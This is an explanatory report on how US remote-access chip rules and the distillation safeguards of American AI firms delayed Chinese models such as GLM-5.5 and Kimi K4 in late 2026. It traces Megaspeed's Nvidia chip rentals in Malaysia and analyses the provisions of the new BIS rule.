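# How US Chip Rules and Distillation Curbs Delayed Chinese AI Models in Late 2026

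## What was reported in November 2026, and the background

Z.ai and Moonshot AI are two Beijing companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On November 26, 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power outside China. Reuters' sources pointed to two causes. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, had made their models' answers harder for competitors to use as training data. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad.

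Both practices had helped Chinese labs compete at low cost despite years of US limits on chip sales, and the labs' low prices have attracted customers outside China. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 a million tokens of output (about 750,000 words) cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable, $15 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.40 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In one week that month, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

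### How developers make a model

A language model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces in response to a given input. Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion of them. Setting that many parameters takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, most of which developers do on GPUs (graphics processing units), processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, makes most of the GPUs used for AI. Its Blackwell chips are newer and faster than its H100, which came out in 2022.

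AI models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict text across a vast body of general data. Post-training then teaches it to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is especially useful in post-training, where good worked answers are scarce and expensive. Losing distillation therefore mainly hurts post-training, while a chip shortage hurts both stages, since post-training also needs many chips.

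A developer can distill a stronger model by asking it questions and keeping the answers. This does not require stealing the model's parameters or breaking into a server, as The Next Web explains. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses Z.ai, Moonshot and four other companies of malicious distillation but calls the technique itself legitimate and useful in research.

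A developer can keep a trained model on private servers and sell access to it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Or it can publish the model's parameters, also called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Z.ai and Moonshot both release these open-weight models.

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or customers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips.

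### What Reuters reported

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) is a reprint of the Reuters text. Its news about the two companies comes from anonymous people familiar with them, and the number of sources varies by claim.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Standing on November 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had not done so | Two people | Had happened |
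| Safeguards against distillation were partly responsible | One of those two | Had happened |
| The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later | The same person | Forecast |
| Safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, and it had begun distilling Google and Meta models | One person | Had happened |
| Moonshot was trying harder to rent computing power in Europe | Unnamed sources, number not given | Under way |
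| Moonshot's release interval could stretch from six months to twelve or more | Unnamed sources, number not given | Forecast, if overseas access ends entirely |
| Computing capacity inside China could not make up Moonshot's shortfall | One person | Judgment about the future |

Reuters reported that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but also that it had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. Most likely, the target had already moved from November to December before the new rule threatened to delay it again. The rule was one week old when Reuters published, so it can hardly explain much of a missed November release. The only cause Reuters gives for that earlier delay is the distillation safeguards, citing one person who called them only part of the explanation.

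Moonshot had not missed a release. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) dates its recent major models to July 2025 (Kimi K2), January 2026 (K2.5) and July 2026 (K3). At that pace, Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027. The mid-2027 forecast adds six months and assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. The rule alone does not cause that, since it requires a license only above roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power. The twelve-month gap between K3 and K4 is therefore better read as a bad case for Moonshot than as its schedule.

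The distillation curbs, by contrast, had already affected Moonshot. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, cites one person familiar with the company, who said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that the latest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes. The Information's later article *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* gives this claim some support. Citing people with direct knowledge, it reports that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's Gemini models for the same reason.

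Some later coverage was less precise than the original report. Faisal's headline describes both GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 as slipping into 2027, though K4 would probably have arrived then anyway. The subheading of The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek, a third Chinese lab, among the companies whose flagship models are stalling. The article itself reports no delayed DeepSeek model, only an internal estimate of how far the company might fall behind.

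Z.ai, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters about the report. Moonshot had earlier disputed a related accusation that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, and credited its own changes to the model's architecture, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026).

### The report of the day before

On November 25 the technology news site The Information had published a gloomier piece, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. It describes the US government and American AI companies clamping down at the same time on tactics that Chinese developers had "long relied on".

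Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, a German summary that draws partly on the news site heise, relays several points from The Information that go beyond the Reuters text. According to the summary, Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, and OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up their countermeasures against distillation in September, partly by giving worse answers to suspicious requests. It also reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that a complete end to distillation could widen the lag behind the best American models to nine months, from between three and six.

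That last figure is the closest either report comes to measuring how much distillation helps. Cornelißen gives it as the lag of Chinese models in general, while The News International, which names no source, gives it as DeepSeek's own. Either way, it is an internal guess by DeepSeek researchers, who assumed a total loss of distillation, much as Moonshot's twelve months assumes a total loss of overseas chips. The two figures can't be added together, because the first is a gap in capability and Moonshot's is a gap between releases.

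The Information also reported, according to Faisal, that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, the strongest sign that access to chips was already shrinking. Faisal dates that report to the previous week, so it may have been an earlier article than the one of November 25. Nvidia had also asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

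Losing access to both chips and distillation is worse than losing either alone, because each can partly make up for the other. Nine days before its report on the delays, Reuters argued that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since Chinese developers can use American models to improve their own. Deccan Chronicle ran that article as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). Conversely, a lab that can no longer distill needs more chips, because it has to develop more of its models' abilities through its own experiments.

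### The two companies

Z.ai is the newer, international name of Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. In January 2025, BIS put the company on the Entity List, which means that sellers need a license to export controlled goods to it. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, one of its main GLM series of models, under its own license at the end of August 2026. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which Constantin calls a stopgap. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5, but Z.ai says that a new design lets it match models of two to three trillion. In January 2026, well before the November reports, Tang Jie, who started the company, told a Beijing conference, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." MEXC's *Top China AI researchers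 say the tech gap with the U.S. is growing* (2026), which quotes Tang's remarks, attributes the gap to the shortage of advanced chips.

Moonshot AI is a younger startup, founded in 2023 by Yang Zhilin, a Tsinghua graduate, and two partners. Its investors include the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and Tencent. Its chatbot and the models behind it are both called Kimi. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. The Information reported at the time that it also took first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks models, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A follow-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download in early November.

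K3 drew attention in Washington as well as in the markets. Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell chips, which US rules are supposed to keep from Chinese firms. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that within about a week of K3's release, BIS was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. An administration official said talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary.

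The two companies are exposed to the new rule to different degrees. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses to train its models and prioritizes providers outside China. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

### US chip controls since 2022

The United States first imposed broad restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS set limits on a chip's computing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia's best products exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which stayed within the limits until BIS tightened them in October 2023. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that the H100 has never been legally available in China and that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries cannot legally buy it either.

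In April 2025 the US government also began requiring a license for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market. By June, TechNode (2025) was linking the shortage of H20s to delays at DeepSeek, which had not yet released its R2 model. DeepSeek's chief executive was also unhappy with R2's performance, so even then the shortage was only part of the explanation.

The controls have also loosened at times. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) discusses the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have governed access to AI computing power worldwide. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China.

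Two weaknesses in the controls were visible even before DeepSeek's low-cost models startled the industry in early 2025, according to Brookings. The first was a busy black market. Allen's industry sources told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was underway by early 2024. The second was remote access, since a Chinese lab could look for a data center abroad and run its calculations on the chips there without smuggling any.

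## How Chinese labs came to rent American chips abroad

Until November 2026, US export controls on advanced GPUs covered shipments but not remote access. By early 2025, one operator in Southeast Asia was recording deals worth billions of dollars to provide that access.

### From the server maker to the finished model

Nvidia's chips pass through several companies before Chinese customers rent them. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers, which they sell to data-center operators directly or through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In the best-documented rental arrangement, the buyer was Megaspeed of Singapore, a "neocloud", or company that mainly rents out GPUs.

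Two people described the next steps to The New York Times, as Stanciuc (2026) relays in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer of a regional company such as Megaspeed. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money, then bought Nvidia chips and placed them in data centers that other companies ran. Alibaba and its own customers then used the chips remotely. Alibaba committed first because a young company could hardly have raised that much money otherwise.

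A developer trains a model this way by sending code and training data to the rented servers, running the training for weeks or months, and copying the finished parameters home. This can all be done over the internet, but some developers carried the data by hand. Fortune (2025) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to take the finished models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking such reports.

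Either way, no chip enters China. The finished model is easy to move. At one byte per parameter, even a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion on companies that let customers store data or run programs on the companies' computers. It said that providing computing capacity is not in itself subject to its export rules (BIS 2009). The reason, which BIS restated in a November 2014 opinion on software that customers use online without downloading it, is that the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled goods, software or technology to the user.

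Under the same opinions, the provider is also not the exporter of anything the user chooses to transfer, according to DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarized them. On that reading, a data center in Johor exported nothing when a Chinese lab downloaded a model it had trained there. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before the new rule, US controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a license.

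The two opinions were a weak basis for a trade of that size. They answered questions about ordinary business computing, and BIS wrote them years before it restricted any AI chips. The law firm Nixon Peabody warned in *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) that BIS had addressed only a limited range of scenarios and had left users responsible for compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) pointed out that BIS was the only main US export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing. A provider was also still exporting if it gave customers controlled software or technical information along with the computing time.

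The opinions covered the service, but their most important limit was that shipping Nvidia's chips to Malaysia remained an export. Reuters notes in *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, that US rules from 2023 aimed to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could not legally buy the chips either. So a lawful rental required an operator that was not itself Chinese and chips that stayed where the operator had declared them. US officials doubt that Megaspeed's chips stayed where it declared them, and the company's origins raise questions about whether it is itself Chinese.

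### Megaspeed's purchases

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report that Free Malaysia Today ran as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* identifies Megaspeed as the former 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Nvidia's sales team had introduced Alibaba to Huang in 2022, according to Stanciuc, who cites The Information.

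A letter from Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly two percent of its American supplier's worldwide data-center sales in the previous year. Later reports give three larger totals, which measure different things:

- Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays.
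- The Journal also reported that Megaspeed arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for chips "destined for" Chinese companies. That phrase could mean remote use or physical delivery.
- Reuters counted $13.3 billion across 110 internal records from 2024 and 2025. This sum includes deposits, loans, contract amendments and overlapping transactions.

Only the first figure measures chips that Megaspeed actually bought.

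The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters summary of the records, lists large individual purchases by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The seller was Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. The last two columns below are calculations that assume the usual eight GPUs per server, and 72 per module of the GB300, a Blackwell product that Nvidia sells as a complete rack.

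| Order | Listed value | Price per server or rack | Implied GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,900 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,700 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 | 18,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | $243,000 | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 racks, with added components | $940 million | $3.8 million | 17,900 |

Together these orders come to about 70,000 GPUs for $2.5 billion, which is consistent with total purchases of more than $4 billion. The H100s and H200s cost about $30,000 each and the GB300s about $52,000. Reuters could not establish which of the recorded transactions went through, so 70,000 is the number of GPUs ordered, and the number in use may be lower.

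### Speedmatrix, Alibaba and the site in Johor

Five people told The New York Times that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center that the Malaysian conglomerate YTL built in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A May 2025 entry in Megaspeed's records describes a matching lease with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years, at $897 million, with a $300 million bank guarantee.

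YTL Power, the group's utility company, denied helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs and told SoyaCincau that it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (*YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). Its claim of compliance is compatible with the Times' account, because hosting chips for a remote Chinese customer was generally legal at the time.

Public filings show that Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). The agreement dates from June 2024 and was still active on November 11, 2026. Apex would have a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations.

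In May 2026, Culper Research, an American short seller, had alleged that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claim calls for caution, but records that Reuters later reviewed support the general idea. They list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing modules, and another of $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per unit, close to what Speedmatrix paid for a GB300 rack. By depositing roughly the full price of the machines, Apex was in effect financing them.

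Other entries connect specific hardware to Alibaba. Each GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, and each GPU performs about 2.5 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) at the precision commonly used in training. The 249 racks in the table provide 249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops. Apex's entries include a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement for exactly that amount, due by the end of February 2026. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Another Apex agreement, for $445 million, covers 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the largest H200 order.

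Speedmatrix seems to have bought much of this equipment with Alibaba already in mind as the customer. Under the 2023 rules, the shipments may have needed licenses, even though the rental did not, if chips bought to fill Alibaba's orders, perhaps with Alibaba's money, counted as acquired on its behalf. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had obtained the required licenses. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

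### How much Chinese computing this was

An H100 or H200 performs about one petaflop at the same precision, so the five orders in the table have the computing power of nearly 100,000 H100s. The new US rule requires a license above 750 H100s, and the orders total about 130 times that threshold.

Alibaba's full demand was probably larger. The 615 modules alone would equal more than 110,000 H100s if they were GB300 racks, though they may overlap with the other entries. Apex also had arrangements for projects in Thailand and Indonesia, including one for 625 systems at about $340 million. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

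The rental price is harder to determine. The records show that Megaspeed and Apex had monthly service agreements worth $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024, but the published details do not include the number of GPUs covered. If the $1.1 billion agreement runs until March 2028, as Apex's main agreement does, Alibaba would pay roughly $3.40 per GPU per hour.

No reliable public figure appears to exist for the share of Chinese AI training that ran on rented chips abroad in 2025 or 2026. Megaspeed's records cover one operator and one very large customer, and they do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese firms used the machines remotely. Even a complete count of rented GPUs would not give the share, because Alibaba's cloud customers also used the chips, and some of that use was probably running finished models rather than training new ones. The total amount of Chinese training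 is just as uncertain, because it includes training on Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

The evidence suggests that the trade was big enough to matter to the companies involved. Alibaba would not have committed billions of dollars to overseas capacity if it could have bought comparable computing power at home. But its contracts are weak evidence of how much smaller labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai rented.

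### The smuggling allegations

Renting and smuggling use the same supply chain until the servers reach Southeast Asia, but a chip smuggled on to Shanghai can't also serve remote customers from Johor. If Megaspeed diverted a large share of its chips, the orders above overstate the rental trade and understate the Nvidia computing power inside China, which the new limits on remote access would not affect.

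Several reports suggest diversion, though the evidence varies in strength. Two people told The New York Times that chips meant for data centers like the one in Johor were sometimes smuggled into China. According to an earlier investigation cited in Senator Cotton's letter, US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-center capacity seemed to account for. Unopened boxes and excess imports are suspicious, but a company could also have both if it bought servers faster than its landlords could finish buildings.

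In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The report is more direct evidence that restricted chips reached China, but the internal records Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware going there.

Inquisitr cites Politico's report that Megaspeed is accused of arranging to funnel hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China. This is the largest claim and the hardest to reconcile with the rest. At $30,000 each, the reported $4 billion would buy only about 130,000 GPUs, and some of those apparently ran in Malaysia. Either Megaspeed bought far more than reported, or the accusation includes orders that other companies placed or that were never filled.

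Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry said on November 13 that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*.

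### Jensen Huang's resignation and the blacklisting

The case became a crisis for Nvidia on October 29, 2026, when The New York Times reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese spy. She had by then left Megaspeed, which said she departed in August 2025. Jensen Huang acknowledged the affair. Two people told the Times that Alice Huang and her husband had boasted of her relationship with him when she pitched the business to investors in Shanghai in 2023. Reuters could not verify the reports that she had helped arrange smuggling deals, or her alleged links to the Chinese government. China called the accusations groundless.

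Huang resigned on November 12, as Daily Maverick's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported. BIS issued its rule on remote access four days later. Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him on November 23. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that President Trump, citing the attorney general, said investigators had found no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls. Huang's return did not resolve what Nvidia had known about its customer's chips.

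Hours after the reinstatement, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other entities on the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the department's filing, which cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. A finding of risk is a lower bar than proof that Megaspeed had smuggled anything.

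The practical effect for Alibaba is much the same. Neither Megaspeed nor Apex can now obtain advanced American chips without a license. Nvidia said it did not plan to sell to Aivres, the server maker that had supplied Speedmatrix. By December 3, the large data-center company DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix over the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

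## The US rule on remote access to advanced chips

Since November 19, 2026, a supplier of advanced American chips has needed a US license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A data center that later starts renting to such customers also needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security set both requirements in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

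The rule controls the supply of the chips and any later change in their use, rather than treating rental itself as an export, so BIS did not have to withdraw its old opinions that providing computing capacity falls outside its rules. Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS's earlier position survives but is now much narrower. Rentals on the scale of Alibaba's in Johor now need a license, while small ones still do not.

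### Where the rule came from

BIS was studying overseas chip rentals well before the Megaspeed scandal broke. Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) that by August 7, after the release of Kimi K3, the agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. By the end of August, the US government was considering limits on remote use, according to Wang's *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* added that the measure could help the Commerce Department counter criticism.

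The scandal around Jensen Huang more likely sped up the rule than caused it. The rule was released four days after he resigned, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal, but work on it had started at least three months earlier.

The announcement also contains an odd detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes export controls itself, so other parts of the administration had apparently taken the lead. ("Super intelligence" is simply the administration's term for AI, which a presidential order introduced.)

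*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice and comment for the 132-page rule. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before the public can comment on it.

Congress had been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or cloud services. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, helped by a widely perceived gap in the agency's powers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The November rule works around that gap by attaching conditions to chip shipments, which BIS clearly has the power to regulate.

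### Who needs a license

The main provision is § 744.24, a new section of the US export regulations. It requires a license to export advanced chips from the United States, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that provides significant computing power to a covered company. The data center can be anywhere in the world.

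US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will use the machines. The rule requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

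The rule covers a customer if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5. That group consists of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Where the customer signs the contract makes no difference, so the rule treats a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba like Alibaba. The rule also covers indirect access, for example when a data center rents to a reseller that serves a Chinese lab.

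The obligation continues after delivery. Suppose a German operator buys 2,000 H100s for German customers and a year later rents them to a lab in Beijing. The seller did not know about this and did nothing wrong, but the operator needs a license because it is changing the use of the chips, even though they have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original sale.

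Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the controls either. US export rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption is unavailable when a company knows of a prohibited use, so in that case the rules still cover a server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips.

BIS says it will review license applications case by case, so it could approve some. But it also says the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. An AI lab such as Moonshot is therefore unlikely to get a license for such training.

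The rule exempts one type of use, commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. These need no license because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a good deal to Chinese internet companies with customers abroad. It may be hard to enforce, since a company can quickly switch the same GPUs from running a recommender system to training a language model.

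### The five countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips to enter or change hands in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS says these countries present an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or an assistant to the president.

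Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports certain information. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local ones. A Malaysian operator, for example, has to wait for a license before it can install new Nvidia chips, while an American competitor in the same country does not.

In simple cases, the two requirements work out as follows.

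| Transaction | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A German operator rents 2,000 newly bought H100s to a Beijing AI lab | Yes, because of the customer |
| The operator rents the lab only 500 H100s and has no other covered customers or linked sites | No |
| The operator rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese online retailer for product recommendations | No, under the recommender exception |
| A Malaysian operator buys H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
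| An American cloud company sends H100s to its own data center in Malaysia for American customers | No, but the exporter must report it |
| The American company later rents 2,000 of those H100s to the Beijing lab | Yes, because of the customer |

The first row matters for Moonshot, which was looking for more computing power in Europe. The five-country requirement doesn't apply to European data centers, but large rentals to Chinese companies need a license there too.

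The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip. The effect depends on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. This change is meant to stop Chinese companies from having powerful chips made in third countries. Separately, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework.

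### How much computing power is allowed

The rule treats computing power above 12,000,000 TPP as significant. TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It can perform half as many 16-bit operations per second, but each counts double, so the result is the same.

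The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which each have a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the threshold. The GB300s that Speedmatrix ordered have a TPP of at least 40,000 each, so 300 or fewer reach it, or about four racks. Speedmatrix's largest listed order was for 249 racks.

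TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long the customer can use them. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. With 760 GPUs, the same training run would take about five months, so a Chinese lab could still train a model of that kind abroad without a license. Training a current flagship this way would take too long. Kimi K3, for example, has about four times as many parameters as V3, and labs also need many chips for experiments before the final training run.

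It is less clear whether each Chinese customer gets its own allowance or all of them share one. When explaining the main requirement, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a covered country, and Wiley's summary also uses the singular. That suggests a separate count for each customer. But BIS refers to "companies" when describing later changes of use and existing services, and so does Morrison Foerster when describing the threshold itself.

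If BIS counts each customer separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese labs without a license, but if it adds them together, the second lab would take the data center over the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, which makes most sense if BIS counts those customers together. The firm also urges companies to comment on how the totals are calculated. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will assume that all covered customers share one limit.

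The same limit applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites connected to work as one system, with workloads split between them and copies of the same data kept at each. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster between two connected buildings.

### Deadlines and earlier deployments

The rule took effect on November 19, but data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Johnson's article incorrectly says that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Chips already on their way to a buyer have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. Comments on the rule are due by January 19, 2027.

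A Chinese lab that was lawfully renting chips in mid-November therefore did not have to stop on November 19. But getting more chips became harder, because the rule applied immediately to new deliveries and new customers.

Under the rule, operators that miss the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this unusual penalty because it has little else to attach a license requirement to when the chips don't move and the customer doesn't change. The agency can still refuse the operator new chips, which is a serious threat to any company that wants Nvidia's next generation.

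According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. That requirement clearly covers chips delivered to a Chinese company. If it also covers chips that a Malaysian operator bought to rent to Alibaba, part of the rental trade was illegal before November.

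Wiley, by contrast, reads the old rules as having allowed such access. The dispute matters to operators now deciding whether to apply for a license, because an application would presumably have to describe their existing Chinese business to an agency that may regard some of it as a past violation.

### Where the rule may leak

A lab could rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at every one. This would help little with pretraining, which requires thousands of GPUs to exchange results every few seconds. If the lab connected the sites closely enough to train one model across them, they might well count as linked.

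Post-training is easier to divide because much of it consists of having a model attempt problems and grading the results, which separate clusters can do with little communication. They can also run small experiments and serve finished models to customers this way. Splitting is therefore more likely to preserve a lab's research and post-training than its ability to pretrain a very large model.

Hidden ownership is harder to deal with. The headquarters test works well for Alibaba, whose parent company is publicly known, but less well for a new company in Singapore with local directors and a Chinese backer several steps removed. US officials were still investigating Megaspeed, for example, two years after they began. A data center would have to uncover this kind of ownership within weeks and without investigators' legal powers.

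A Chinese lab might also move its headquarters abroad. The rule requires companies to check for Chinese ownership and control, but the license requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A relocated company may still count as Chinese if its managers work in China.

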